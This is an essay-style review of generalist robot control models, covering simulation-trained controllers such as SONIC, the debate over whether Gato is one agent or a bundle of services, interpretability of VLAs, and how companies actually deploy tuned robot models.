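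These sprinters are extreme specialists. One robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, then hit a padded barrier and fell. Dennis Hong, a mechanical engineer at UCLA, told ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) that the more meaningful questions are whether robots can stop safely, notice obstacles and recover from mistakes. In the final the next day, the robots collapsed one after another beyond the finish line, and helpers carried some away on stretchers, according to Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026).

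Some recent evidence on finger control comes from generalist models such as Gemini Robotics 2, which can tie knots. But tying a knot is a different task from DeXtreme's, in which the hand has to keep turning a loose object without dropping it.

### Why demonstrations work less well here

Most VLAs learn from recordings of people steering robots by remote control. This works for an arm bolted to a table because the arm can stay still if the operator hesitates. A running humanoid would fall over during such a pause, and no person could choose the torques for all its joints many times a second.

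Videos of people running do not solve the problem because they show where the limbs go but not how hard the feet push. A robot's parts also weigh different amounts from a person's, and its motors behave differently from muscles, so copying a runner's joint angles moment by moment could make it fall. When a person turns an object in their hand, the fingers hide many of the points of contact from the camera. These gaps may explain why Yuan and colleagues' VLA learned more about the wrist than about the fingers from human video.

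Speed is another obstacle for VLAs, which must both issue commands often enough and react quickly to new images. Rudin and colleagues' walking policy issues 50 commands a second. VLAs can match that rate by predicting actions in chunks, but they then act on old images. The MonoRace drone flies at up to 100 kilometres an hour, and at that speed it moves about 6 centimetres between motor commands. During π0.6's delay of 108 milliseconds, it would travel 3 metres, twice the width of the gates it flies through.

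Simulation also suits some tasks much better than others. Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal only on rigid ground, since simulators could not reproduce mud or snow well, and it still walked through both. A walking robot can correct for soft ground as it would for a push. A robot folding laundry has to control the cloth itself, so it learns the wrong movements if the simulator bends the cloth incorrectly. It is also easier to calculate whether a robot is moving at 1 metre a second than whether it has folded a shirt neatly.

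Developers therefore have good reason to teach robots to fold shirts from demonstrations and to walk in simulation. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) describes the resulting split, in which most VLAs control fairly stable machines such as arms and wheeled humanoids, while other models keep full-size humanoids balanced. The models that handle balance are also becoming generalists.

### One controller for many movements

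Rewards are the main obstacle to a general walking controller. The nine-term reward above works for walking, but dancing or getting up from the floor would need a different one. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving the robot the single task of following a recorded human movement. Every frame supplies a target pose, so the same reward works for walking, boxing and crawling.

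The NVIDIA team adapted about 700 hours of motion capture to the joints of the Unitree G1 humanoid and removed movements that the robot could not perform, such as sitting on chairs that weren't in the simulator. A simulated robot then learned by RL to follow the remaining 611 hours. The recordings give the positions, and the simulator provides the forces, which human video lacks. Training took seven days on 128 graphics processors and produced a network with 42 million parameters.

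SONIC followed 99.6% of movements from categories missing from its training data, compared with 98.0% for a smaller version with 1.2 million parameters. The larger network failed about a fifth as often. In a test with another simulator, SONIC succeeded 98.5% of the time, compared with 82.0% for BeyondMimic, an earlier controller. That gap is partly due to training data, since BeyondMimic learned from a different collection. On the real robot, SONIC completed 123 of 124 movements.

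Luo and colleagues also compared SONIC with OpenHomie, a specialist controller trained to walk at a commanded speed while the arms do something else. In simulated tests at speeds from 0 to 5 metres a second, SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86. But OpenHomie began to fail above about 2 metres a second, so most of the range was too fast for it, and a specialist built for running would be a harder comparison. The test still shows that learning to dance and crawl need not make a controller worse at walking.

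SONIC comes closer to replacing specialists than Gato did, at least for movement. It needs no tuning for each movement and can follow new ones. Its training data came from people, so nobody had to build a dancing specialist and a boxing specialist first, which satisfies the fourth condition. But a user, a motion planner or another model has to supply the movement.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) accepts a wider range of instructions. A user can give it a movement to follow, a pose to reach or a reward to maximise, and the same policy responds without retraining. It builds on forward-backward models, a type of RL in which a network B turns each state s of the robot into a vector. For a reward r, the prompt is the average

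z = average of r(s) · B(s)

over many recorded states. States with a high reward count for more, so the vector z points towards the kind of behaviour the user wants. For a target pose, z is simply B of that pose. The policy receives z along with the robot's sensor readings, just as a generalist policy receives a goal g.

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) had earlier done this with a simulated humanoid. BFM-Zero used randomised physics to transfer the method to a real Unitree G1. Rewards may be more flexible prompts than recorded movements, since a user can ask for "keep the head low and move left" without finding someone to perform it.

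Controlling different robots with one policy is a separate problem. Rudin and colleagues used the same set-up for several robots but trained a new policy for each. An older ANYmal and an ANYmal carrying an arm needed no changes to the reward. The smaller Unitree A1 needed adjustments to its motor settings and penalties, and the two-legged Cassie needed an extra reward for standing on one foot. When training takes 20 minutes, training a separate policy for each robot takes little extra time.

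A single policy could learn to walk with many different bodies if developers varied the simulated body as widely as they vary the ground. They already vary the body to a small extent. DeXtreme's policy trained on hands with between 0.4 and 1.5 times the normal mass, and most of MonoRace's networks trained on drones whose motors and aerodynamics varied by 40% or more. Those ranges make a policy tolerant of differences between copies of one machine. Going from four legs to two is a much larger change, because even the number of outputs is different.

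### When a VLA commands the controller

A generalist that cannot balance a robot can still use a separate controller to do so. Luo and colleagues' system pairs a VLA, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, with a controller called SONIC.

1. The developers train SONIC in simulation and then leave it unchanged.
2. A person wearing a headset and ankle trackers performs a task, such as walking to a table and picking up a can. SONIC makes the robot follow while keeping its balance, and the system records the camera images and movements.
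3. The developers fine-tune the VLA on these recordings. It learns to predict 64 numbers that describe the movement of the whole body, in SONIC's own compressed code, and 14 more for the joints of the hands.
4. At run time, the VLA chooses the movement from its camera images and instructions, and SONIC turns it into joint targets.

The operator never has to control the robot's balance, which removes the obstacle to collecting demonstrations. The robot averaged 75% success across five tasks, including 90% at putting an apple on a plate and 70% at opening a bin by stepping on its pedal. In the hardest task, the robot had to pick up a can, walk to the bin, press the pedal with one foot while balancing on the other, and drop the can in. It succeeded in six of ten attempts. These rates are rough because there were so few attempts.

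When the VLA predicted commands as ordinary body poses instead of in SONIC's code, average success on three of the tasks fell from 68% to 27%, and the robot never completed the task with the can. The poses produced jerky movements and poor control of direction. The simulation-trained controller therefore acts as a safety layer and also provides a code that makes the VLA's task easier to learn.

Like Helix 02, this arrangement fails the fifth condition, which requires a single system at run time. The VLA also seems to have needed a separate fine-tuned copy for most of the tasks, since Luo and colleagues mention a shared policy only for picking up different objects. But the movement controller is specialised for the robot's body rather than for a task, so a new household job does not require another one.

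None of these experiments tests a VLA against a simulation-trained specialist at the same physical skill. SONIC and OpenHomie learned in simulation, and GR00T depended on SONIC for its balance. The closest evidence is Berman and colleagues' finding that general models did better when they commanded a trained walking policy than when they balanced a four-legged robot themselves. A fairer test would train a VLA to output joint targets for a walking robot, perhaps by distilling a controller like SONIC into it, and then push that robot and one controlled by the specialist on the same rough ground. Gemini Robotics 2 may be a step in this direction, but Google DeepMind did not publish such a comparison with its release.

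## Is a generalist policy one agent or a bundle of prompted services?

When a VLA chooses a robot's movements and a separate controller keeps the robot upright, the system has distinct parts. Gato uses one network for everything, but some of its first readers thought it was also a collection of separate skills, stored in the same weights. The same doubt applies to the VLAs that followed.

### The dispute over Gato

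In a 2022 online discussion, a machine-learning researcher thought that Gato clearly compresses many trained policies into one network but does nothing beyond that. The researcher compared it to a cloud folder containing all the RL policies, with a short script that picks which one to load. On this view, prompting Gato is like choosing a file. Anyone who wants a new skill has to fine-tune, as they would with a file from the folder, and they might do better to spend their whole budget fine-tuning the policy for the most similar task, which would usually be a much smaller network.

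Another commenter replied that the files often don't exist or can't do the job. People wrote Gato's text and captions, so no policy produced them. In other projects, the demonstrations might come from a search program too slow to run on a robot, or from since-deleted policies. An expert may also depend on information that only a simulator can supply, as Gato's BabyAI teacher and original stacking expert did, although for stacking the folder could hold Lee and colleagues' camera-based student instead.

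A student can also outperform its teacher. If the teacher picks the right action 90% of the time and otherwise makes random mistakes, a student that always takes the most probable action will make none of those mistakes, while a stored file would repeat them.

Covering Gato's 604 tasks with separate models would take far fewer than 604 of them. According to *A Generalist Agent*, a single RL agent trained on only 18 tasks supplied the demonstrations for all 254 DeepMind Lab tasks. Gato therefore learned more than 40% of its control tasks by copying an agent that was already a modest generalist.

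In a separate discussion, one commenter saw Gato as slight evidence for Drexler's future of AI services, because it was generally no better than specialised agents and text didn't seem to help it with images. The commenter still thought a single general system much more likely. Someone replied that Gato was "strong evidence for monolithic AGIs", because training one network on many games had been notoriously difficult, yet a very small model had learned hundreds of tasks without trouble. They added that the first GPT models had also done worse than specialised models, so what mattered was whether the approach would improve with size.

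DeepLearning.AI, an education company, took a middle position in *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*. It found the signs of generalisation in DeepMind's fine-tuning experiments fascinating, but was not very interested in one giant network doing the work of 600 small ones.

Both sides were partly right. The researcher expected the best training mix to lie between one closely related task and everything at once, and later experiments with pooled robot data mostly support this. The researcher also thought that Gato's text training went unused, but web data became very valuable to robots once developers started from large vision-language models. The reply was right that a network of Gato's size was poor evidence of whether such data could help.

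### Why the formula settles nothing

A prompt for Gato and an instruction for a VLA both enter the policy as g in π(a | o, g). It is tempting to treat this as proof of unity, since there is only one function π. But we can write any set of separate policies in the same form. Given N policies π₁ to π_N, define

π(a | o, g) = Σ [g = i] · πᵢ(a | o)

where the sum runs over the tasks i, and [g = i] is 1 if the prompt asks for task i and 0 otherwise. This is the folder and its script, expressed as one function. It could even be one neural network, with N blocks side by side, a switch that activates one of them, and a single file holding all the weights. The reverse also works. If we hold g fixed, the most tightly integrated policy becomes an ordinary single-task policy, and going through every g gives a list of them.

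The form of the function therefore can't tell us whether the tasks share anything. For that we have to look at the weights. If S weights serve every task and each task needs p more of its own, the total is

size = S + N · p

A well-integrated policy shares many parameters across tasks (large S) and needs few new ones for each added task (small p), whereas a folder of separate models shares none (S = 0) and needs a whole new network for each task.

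Gato's size does not rule out its being a folder of separate networks, one for each of its roughly 600 tasks. Its 1.2 billion parameters come to about 2 million per task, and DQN, the DeepMind RL system that learned individual Atari games in the 2010s, used networks with little more than a million. Two million parameters would be too few for a chatbot, but Gato was poor at dialogue. We need tests on which a folder and an integrated policy would behave differently.

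### Does training on one task change another?

If training a policy on one task changes its behaviour on another, for better or worse, the two tasks must share something, so the policy is more than a bundle of separate services. Gato's weak Atari scores weaken the case for replacing specialists with it, but if training on other tasks interfered with what it learned about Atari, they are also evidence that it isn't just a bundle. If the network ran out of capacity, the scores are weaker evidence, since separate services squeezed into a network of fixed size might also perform worse.

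Later models show more clearly that training on one task can change performance on another, which would not happen if each task had its own separate model. RT-2-X lost much of its ability at another robot's skills when trained without that robot's recordings, and NEO-VLA coped far better with changed scenes after training on questions about images. Fine-tuning on games made SIMA 2 worse at science.

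Ye and colleagues' joint model is more ambiguous. Its scores nearly matched those of separate models, but we would also see this if the network handled each benchmark separately.

### Can the skills combine?

One commenter on *A Generalist Agent* proposed asking Gato to "Stack objects and compose a relevant poem". Gato had trained on both stacking and text, but never on the two together. Two separate services could stack blocks and write a poem, but to be relevant, the poem has to be about the blocks in front of the arm.

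This problem has a more practical version in robotics. Suppose a robot must apply 20 movements to 50 objects. A folder with one file per combination needs 1,000 files. A policy that represents the movement and the object separately has only 70 things to learn and can then handle pairs that weren't in the demonstrations, so we should test it on those pairs.

DeepMind did not really test Gato this way. According to *A Generalist Agent*, the context was too short to hold an informative demonstration of a new task, so DeepMind fine-tuned the network instead. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so success afterwards doesn't show that the original network could combine what it had learned.

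RT-2 passed one test of this kind when it moved a banana to the answer to a sum, combining arithmetic learned from the web with a push learned from robot data. π0.7 went further and folded shirts with a pair of arms for which it had no laundry data. But π0.5 almost always failed on LIBERO-PRO when the instruction named a different object in a familiar scene, even though the task required only a familiar kind of movement with a new target. Xu and colleagues improved the results considerably by changing how they trained the same kind of network. This suggests that the architecture can combine skills, but that narrow fine-tuning can teach a model to memorise whole scenes instead.

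### What the network looks like inside

Oliver Sourbut made a prediction about Gato's internal organisation in *Gato's generalisation*, which he wrote deliberately as a devil's advocate. He considered Gato no more general than the experts it copied, and saw no evidence that it was an agent in a strict sense. His guess was that it works roughly like this:

1. The network learns good ways to represent images, text and sensor readings.
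2. It recognises which domain and task it is in. This is easy, because an Atari screen and a list of joint angles look nothing alike.
3. It tags the input accordingly and sends it down a mostly separate route, where it has more or less memorised the task.
4. It predicts the next token in the usual way.

He called the third step the most speculative. Any generalisation would then come from the first step, because a new task can reuse a good representation of, say, a robot's joints. Some might also come from "burn in", his term for the way training on almost anything moves random weights into a range where they learn faster. He did not expect anything like a general planning core.

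Sourbut also proposed ways to check. Researchers could train a linear classifier to identify the task from each layer's activity, and see whether it starts to succeed suddenly at some depth. They could discard or distort more and more of the activity to find out how little the classifier needs. They could also look for directions in the activity that act as tags.

In an earlier analysis for *A Generalist Agent*, DeepMind took 100 episodes from each of 11 tasks, ran 128 tokens from every episode through the network, and averaged the activity at layer 12, halfway up. It then reduced the averages to a two-dimensional map. Episodes of the same task formed clear clusters, and similar tasks lay near each other. Even the pole-swinging task that DeepMind had left out of training appeared next to a related one.

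This fits Sourbut's prediction, but it would fit almost any other prediction too. The inputs differ so much between tasks that their averages would probably form clusters in any network. Even when two tasks share the same scene, a policy must have different activity somewhere to act differently under two prompts. A fully integrated policy has to distinguish between tasks just as much as a folder does. A better experiment would disable the parts of the network that matter most for one task and measure how much performance drops on the others.

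Averaging over tokens can also hide differences that affect what the robot does. Suppose one number is +1 at the token for the hand and −1 at the token for the cup when the hand should move right, and the signs are reversed when it should move left. The average is 0 in both cases, so the map would show the two situations at the same point. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five VLAs in which averaging over tokens destroyed information critical to the robot's actions, even though the averages looked accurate by the usual measure of reconstruction. Gato's clusters may therefore show which task it was doing but not how it did it.

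### Steering a VLA from inside

Changing a model's internal activity and watching what the robot does gives stronger evidence than mapping that activity. Researchers started doing this with VLAs only recently. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), RT-1's developers visualised its attention and Diffusion Policy's developers studied its actions, but neither group analysed the internal representations.

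A VLA usually begins as a language model, and its layers still work with vectors that researchers can compare with the vectors for words. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, used this to find internal vectors that lined up with ideas such as speed and direction. Strengthening them while the robot was running changed its behaviour without fine-tuning. The VLA had evidently kept some of the language model's concepts and was using them to choose movements.

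Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied four VLAs, including models that output action tokens and models that use flow matching. They trained linear observers, each of which reads a quantity y, such as the height of the gripper, from the activity h:

y = w · h + b

If the reading is too low, their controller changes the activity as little as possible to bring it into the permitted range. For one observer, the smallest change that raises the reading by Δ is

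change in h = Δ · w / |w|²

For example, if w is (3, 4) and the reading has to rise by 0.5, the controller adds (0.06, 0.08) to the activity, since 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. In tests with π0.5, both in LIBERO and on a real arm, the robot stayed within the limits more often and still did its tasks. The controller added only about 1% to the computation.

These results count against the strictest version of the folder view. If every task had its own isolated route, we would expect each route to have a separate speed control, and a direction found on one task would have no effect on another. A single control that works for wiping, stacking and pouring would be good evidence of shared machinery. Researchers could test for one by finding the direction on one family of tasks and applying it to a very different family. Testing a model that also plays games would be especially informative, because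 arm movements already have a lot in common.

Sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity as a small number of active features, sometimes produce features that respond only to images or only to text. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* mentions a method that reduces this split by training the autoencoder differently. A researcher who found separate features for vision and language in a robot's policy might therefore be seeing an artifact of the autoencoder rather than a division in the policy itself.

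According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, as of October 2026 nobody had systematically studied how a VLA's internal computation responds to different kinds of change in an instruction's wording, or where in the action-producing layers this happens. This gap is important because the instruction is supposed to select the task.

### Does a goal outlast its prompt?

Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch a cup and, when the robot is halfway there, tells it to wipe the table instead. A bundle of prompted services would switch to the wiping service and abandon the cup. A system with a lasting goal of its own might fetch the cup first, or come back for it later. It should also find another way to the cup if something blocks the usual route, because a system that can't may only be repeating a habit.

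VLAs sometimes carry on with a task that nobody requested, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests. This is poor evidence of a goal, because models in those tests also reached for objects that were no longer there. A system trying to get an object would have looked for it.

Most VLAs also have little or no memory in which to keep a goal, so a lasting goal would have to be built into the weights, as a preference that affects actions under every prompt. Imitation does build in such preferences. The factor π(a | o) in Xu and colleagues' equation does not depend on the instruction, but it reflects what demonstrators usually did in a given scene and need not be directed at any result.

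Commenters on *A Generalist Agent* disagreed about whether Gato could plan at all. One argued that it only mimics, because it cannot simulate the results of several possible actions and choose the best. Another asked why a network trained to predict tokens could not have learned to do that. Such a network could in principle learn to plan this way, but Gato's training did little to encourage this, since the network never had to predict observations.

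Systems with more memory can keep a goal for longer, but they often lose it. Lumine, which carries its earlier written reasoning forward, still wandered for hours in one game after misreading its quest marker. There is therefore little evidence that goals persist across prompts in robot or game policies, though few experiments have tested this directly. This could easily be different for language models that run for days with their own notes.

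### Weights, skills and goals

People who ask whether Gato is "one agent" may be asking about any of three kinds of unity. Unity of weights means one trained network performs all the tasks. Unity of skills means the network can use what it learns on one task for others, including in new combinations. Unity of goals means the system's actions on different tasks serve the same lasting aim.

The network with 604 blocks and a switch has unity of weights, at least on paper, and nothing else. Real systems are less tidy.

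| System | Weights | Skills | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | One network | Some sharing, mainly between similar tasks | Come from the prompt |
| π0.7 | One VLA, with optional helper networks | Shared across many tasks and several robots | Come from the prompt |
| Language model that calls a VLA | Separate networks | Combined by the language model | Last as long as the language model keeps them |

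Using one set of weights for many tasks counts against Drexler's 2019 expectation of how developers would build AI. It matters less for his other arguments, partly because developers can easily reverse it. Commenters on *A Generalist Agent* pointed out that developers with hundreds of specialist models can now merge them into one fairly easily, and can distil a small specialist back out once a task is common enough to justify the cost. The number of networks may therefore depend on which arrangement is cheapest at the time.

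Unity of skills is a bigger challenge to the view that a generalist policy is a bundle of services. Ngo's argument for merging services depends on that unity, and the evidence from robot arms supports it reasonably well. It is still compatible with Drexler's later view, because a shared foundation that takes little work to adapt still delivers bounded services.

His claim about AGI agents depends on unity of goals. A model that folds shirts, wipes tables and plays Atari is a very broad service if it stops when the prompt ends. Even if it replaced every specialist policy, it would not be the self-directed agent he argued there was little reason to build. The researcher who compared Gato to a folder similarly observed that a person still had to decide what to do with Gato and how to fine-tune it.

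### When a planner calls the policy

When a language model calls a VLA as a tool, the two have separate weights and the VLA may have no goals beyond the current instruction, but the whole system can still pursue one goal for a long time. If the goal is a clean kitchen, the language model keeps track of it, checks the result of each step and chooses the next one. Sharing one set of weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having a unified goal.

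This arrangement resembles Drexler's picture in that a planner coordinates bounded services, but he located general ability in the pool of services. In one online exchange, a participant doubted that narrow modules could be combined into a capable generalist without a lot of work to integrate them. Others thought that language models now do that work. If so, most of the generality is in the planner, which uses the other modules as tools.

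Replacing one part at a time can show where the system's general ability comes from. If a better planner improves performance on many tasks while the VLA stays the same, the planner contributes much of that ability. Gemini Robotics ER 2 directed the same robots better than its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra's very different RoboDojo scores suggest that the tools matter too. On familiar tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than with a language model overriding it. The general ability seems to be spread across the system, with the planner contributing most when the task is new.

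Whether such a system is a service or an agent then depends largely on how people run it. If someone asks it to clear the table and it stops when the table is clear, it is acting as a service. If its owner gives it a standing instruction to look after the house, lets it choose its own tasks and never resets its memory, it is much closer to an agent, even though the same VLA moves the arm in both cases.

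## Do companies deploy one robot model or many tuned ones?

A company that buys a general robot model can run it unchanged or tune it for its own robot and job. In late 2026, most customers whose methods are public tune it. Most performance figures come from robot developers and their partners, and customers have published little beyond descriptions of the work.

### Physical Intelligence and its partners

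Physical Intelligence makes models for other companies' robots. In October 2026, it opened a test version of an API that lets outside developers use its models over the internet. According to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a customer uploads recordings from its own robot and fine-tunes a model on Physical Intelligence's computers. The tuned model then controls the robot from the cloud. When the robot fails, the customer records more demonstrations of the part that went wrong and tunes the model again.

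Almond, which builds a two-armed robot, spent four days on this process before filming the robot smoothing the edges of spacers used in its own assembly. Another partner, Actor, has a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck with no operator on board the loader. The announcement gives no success rates for either and mentions that some early sites had network connection problems. According to Sacra's *Physical Intelligence*, a profile for investors, these examples demonstrate adaptation, and the company does not claim that one unchanged model can do every task reliably.

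In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) released accounts written by two earlier partners: Weave Robotics, whose robots fold laundry, and Ultra, whose robots pack online orders. Weave measures autonomy as a percentage of total time, and its remote staff step in when the robot needs help. Ultra's robot packed customers' orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) attributes to co-founder Sergey Levine figures of 92% autonomy for Weave's robot at a San Francisco laundry and 165 items an hour for order packing.

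If both companies define autonomy in the same way, people controlled Ultra's robot (96.4% autonomy) for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and would need to control Weave's (92%) for about 38. One remote worker could therefore look after at most 27 robots at Ultra's level or 12 at Weave's, and only if no two robots ever needed help at once. Autonomy doesn't measure speed or quality, so a robot that folded shirts slowly and badly without help would score 100%.

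Both partners used fine-tuned versions of π0.6. Neither reports how many hours of demonstrations this took, so we can't compare the effort with building a specialist from scratch. Ultra says its robots start useful work within hours of arriving at an existing workstation. It also splits packing into smaller steps and gives the robot an instruction for each, which lets the robot handle more variations in how customers work. One tuned version may serve many warehouses, with the instructions covering the differences between them.

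Physical Intelligence also added Weave's recordings to π0.6's pretraining data, then fine-tuned the model as before. This halved the number of interventions per load of laundry and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. Adding Ultra's recordings in the same way raised Ultra's packing rate. Pretraining on the laundry data evidently improved the model in ways that fine-tuning alone did not. The partners reported these results themselves, but the results come from paying customers' laundry and orders, so they are better evidence of practical value than a laboratory test.

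Physical Intelligence had no revenue yet in October, according to people familiar with its finances who spoke to Bloomberg (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Its partners do earn money from their robots. In *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, an article by the Chinese outlet AIX财经 published on 钛媒体, one developer of robot applications expected robot makers to pay to test the API. He doubted that the companies using the robots would accept a continuing fee, particularly in China, where labour is often cheap enough that a robot saves little money.

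### Factories and restaurants

BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, is one of the few sites where the customer has publicly described a robot's work. Torka reports in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that a Figure 02 humanoid put sheet-metal parts in place for welding there in 2025, and supported the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months. The number of cars doesn't show how many parts the robot handled or how often it made mistakes.

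In February 2025, the chief executive of Figure, the robot's maker, wrote that a "fleet" of humanoids was already doing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. But a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that one robot had practised outside working hours until some time in March, and had since done the same limited task during live production.

The newer Figure 03 sorts parts from large containers onto a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. A BMW spokesperson told Automotive Logistics that the company is still validating this use and has no target number of robots to announce (*Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*). BMW's head of logistics at the plant told the New York Times that the robots are "still slower than humans" (quoted in Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026).

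Figure 03 runs Helix 02, the controller whose three networks run at different speeds. Figure has described the original Helix as a single set of weights for all behaviours, but the BMW robot has one job, so its work there can't show whether the same weights could do other jobs. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* argues that fixed motions can't do this sorting reliably, because parts shift and turn in their containers. That is a good reason to use a learned policy, but a specialist policy could also learn to handle shifting parts. According to The Robot Report, BMW is also testing Hexagon's wheeled humanoid at its Leipzig plant, so it has not settled on one supplier's system.

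The delivery-robot company Robot.com had placed nearly 40 of its R-noid wheeled humanoids with about a dozen customers by June 2026, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026), which draws on a Business Insider report. One of them loads food into delivery robots at a golf course in New York and helps staff pack orders. The company plans R-noid roles in restaurants, packing, picking, tidying and reception. It is developing a custom model for the robot with Physical Intelligence, and could end up using one model for all five roles or a tuned copy for each.

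Skild AI appears to be well ahead of its rival Physical Intelligence in sales. Popa (2026), in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*, reports that the company says its revenue has reached a rate of $100 million a year. Skild has hundreds of robots working in factories, according to Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*. These figures show that factories will pay for software from a company that builds general models, but not whether those factories all use the same weights.

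Humanoids have had few commercial uses so far. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by the founder of LinkerBot, a robotics company, that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand do actual work, with most of the others bought for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records, reported revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026 and had three robots at its best-known customer. Sacra lists Agility among companies that rely on conventional motion planning, so even a working humanoid may not contain a general model. The logistics company GXO may use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

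### Machines built for one job

Boston Dynamics' Stretch is a warehouse robot that unloads boxes from trailers and shipping containers. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) gives the fleet's current rate as about 800,000 boxes a week. The count comes from the maker, but it is far higher than any that partners of a general robot model have reported.

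Waymo's driverless cars have the strongest record of any single-purpose system here. They give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The company did this analysis itself, but the distance makes it informative, because injury crashes are so rare that a small fleet could drive for years without showing whether it was safer than people. No general robot model has done enough work for anyone to measure its accident rate this way.

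A system that only drives can still meet conditions its developers did not prepare it for. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix.

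The comparison with robot arms is uneven because driving is a huge market, where one task on one kind of vehicle can pay for years of specialised engineering. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* makes a similar point about construction, surgery and warehouse work, each of which "requires an entire company". General models have their best opportunity in jobs too small to support a company like Waymo, such as smoothing spacers or loading food at a golf course. Ordinary machinery is also a strong competitor for simple jobs that never change. Ben Armstrong of MIT told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem".

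### A cheaper way to make specialists

In the cases with published methods, a developer trains one large model on data from many robots, and each customer or line of work gets a tuned copy. This replaces the older practice of building a specialist from scratch, but each tuned copy still does a narrow range of jobs. The pattern is closer to Drexler's remark that generality facilitates specialisation than to the idea of one model for everything.

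When Physical Intelligence released π0's weights in 2025, it predicted that most users would fine-tune the model on small to medium amounts of data from their own robots. π0.7 has since matched fine-tuned specialist models in the company's laboratory without fine-tuning, yet six months later the API was still built around fine-tuning. These facts are compatible because π0.7's training data covered those tasks on the company's own robots, while a customer often brings a robot and a task that its training data did not cover.

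Tuning can also be worth the money when an untuned model works fairly well. If people have to take over whenever the robot gets stuck, the yearly saving from tuning is roughly

saving = (tuned autonomy − untuned autonomy) · hours worked · hourly cost of help

Suppose tuning raises the share of time a robot works without help from 80% to 92%, and an hour of help costs $30. For a robot that folds laundry 4,000 hours a year, tuning saves $14,400 a year, which could easily pay for a few days of tuning. The saving falls to $720 if the robot folds for only 200 hours, and its owner would probably put up with the extra interruptions. Busy sites with one job therefore have a reason to keep tuning long after small or varied sites have stopped.

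Confidentiality could also keep the copies separate. An engineer quoted in the 钛媒体 article warned that a robot company's recordings, including those of failures, are often its most valuable property. If the company uploads them and they go into the shared model, its competitors benefit. Weave and Ultra accepted this arrangement and got better robots, but companies with more data of their own have less to gain from it. Several of the people interviewed nevertheless expected the industry to settle on a few base models, since it makes little sense for every company to train its own.

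### What untuned use would look like

Figure's home trials are the closest example so far of using a robot model without tuning it for each home. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour managed only 9%, so broader training data achieved much of what tuning in each home might have. But Figure ran these trials itself, and few households would pay for a robot that fails at nearly half its chores.

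Skild's newer S1 model is supposed to learn a complex task from a single video. Crow (2026) reports in *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* that the company tested S1 at NVIDIA's Houston factory, says it cuts training time to hours, and plans to deploy it by 2027. Hours of training per task would still count as tuning under the second condition for replacement, though the cost might be so low that customers wouldn't care.

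A direct test would be to run an untuned model and a tuned copy of it on the same robot at a customer's site, then compare their throughput and the minutes of human help they need. Ultra would be a good company to run this test because it has used π0, π0.5 and π0.6 in turn for the same kind of work. If the gap between the tuned and untuned versions shrank with each new model, it would mean that tuning was becoming unnecessary, at least for order packing.

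Customers would also open new sites without recording demonstrations, and a supplier would send every customer the same update instead of retuning each copy. The clearest sign would be a customer whose robot packs orders in the morning and tidies the kitchen in the afternoon with only its instructions changed, and who publishes how often staff had to step in.
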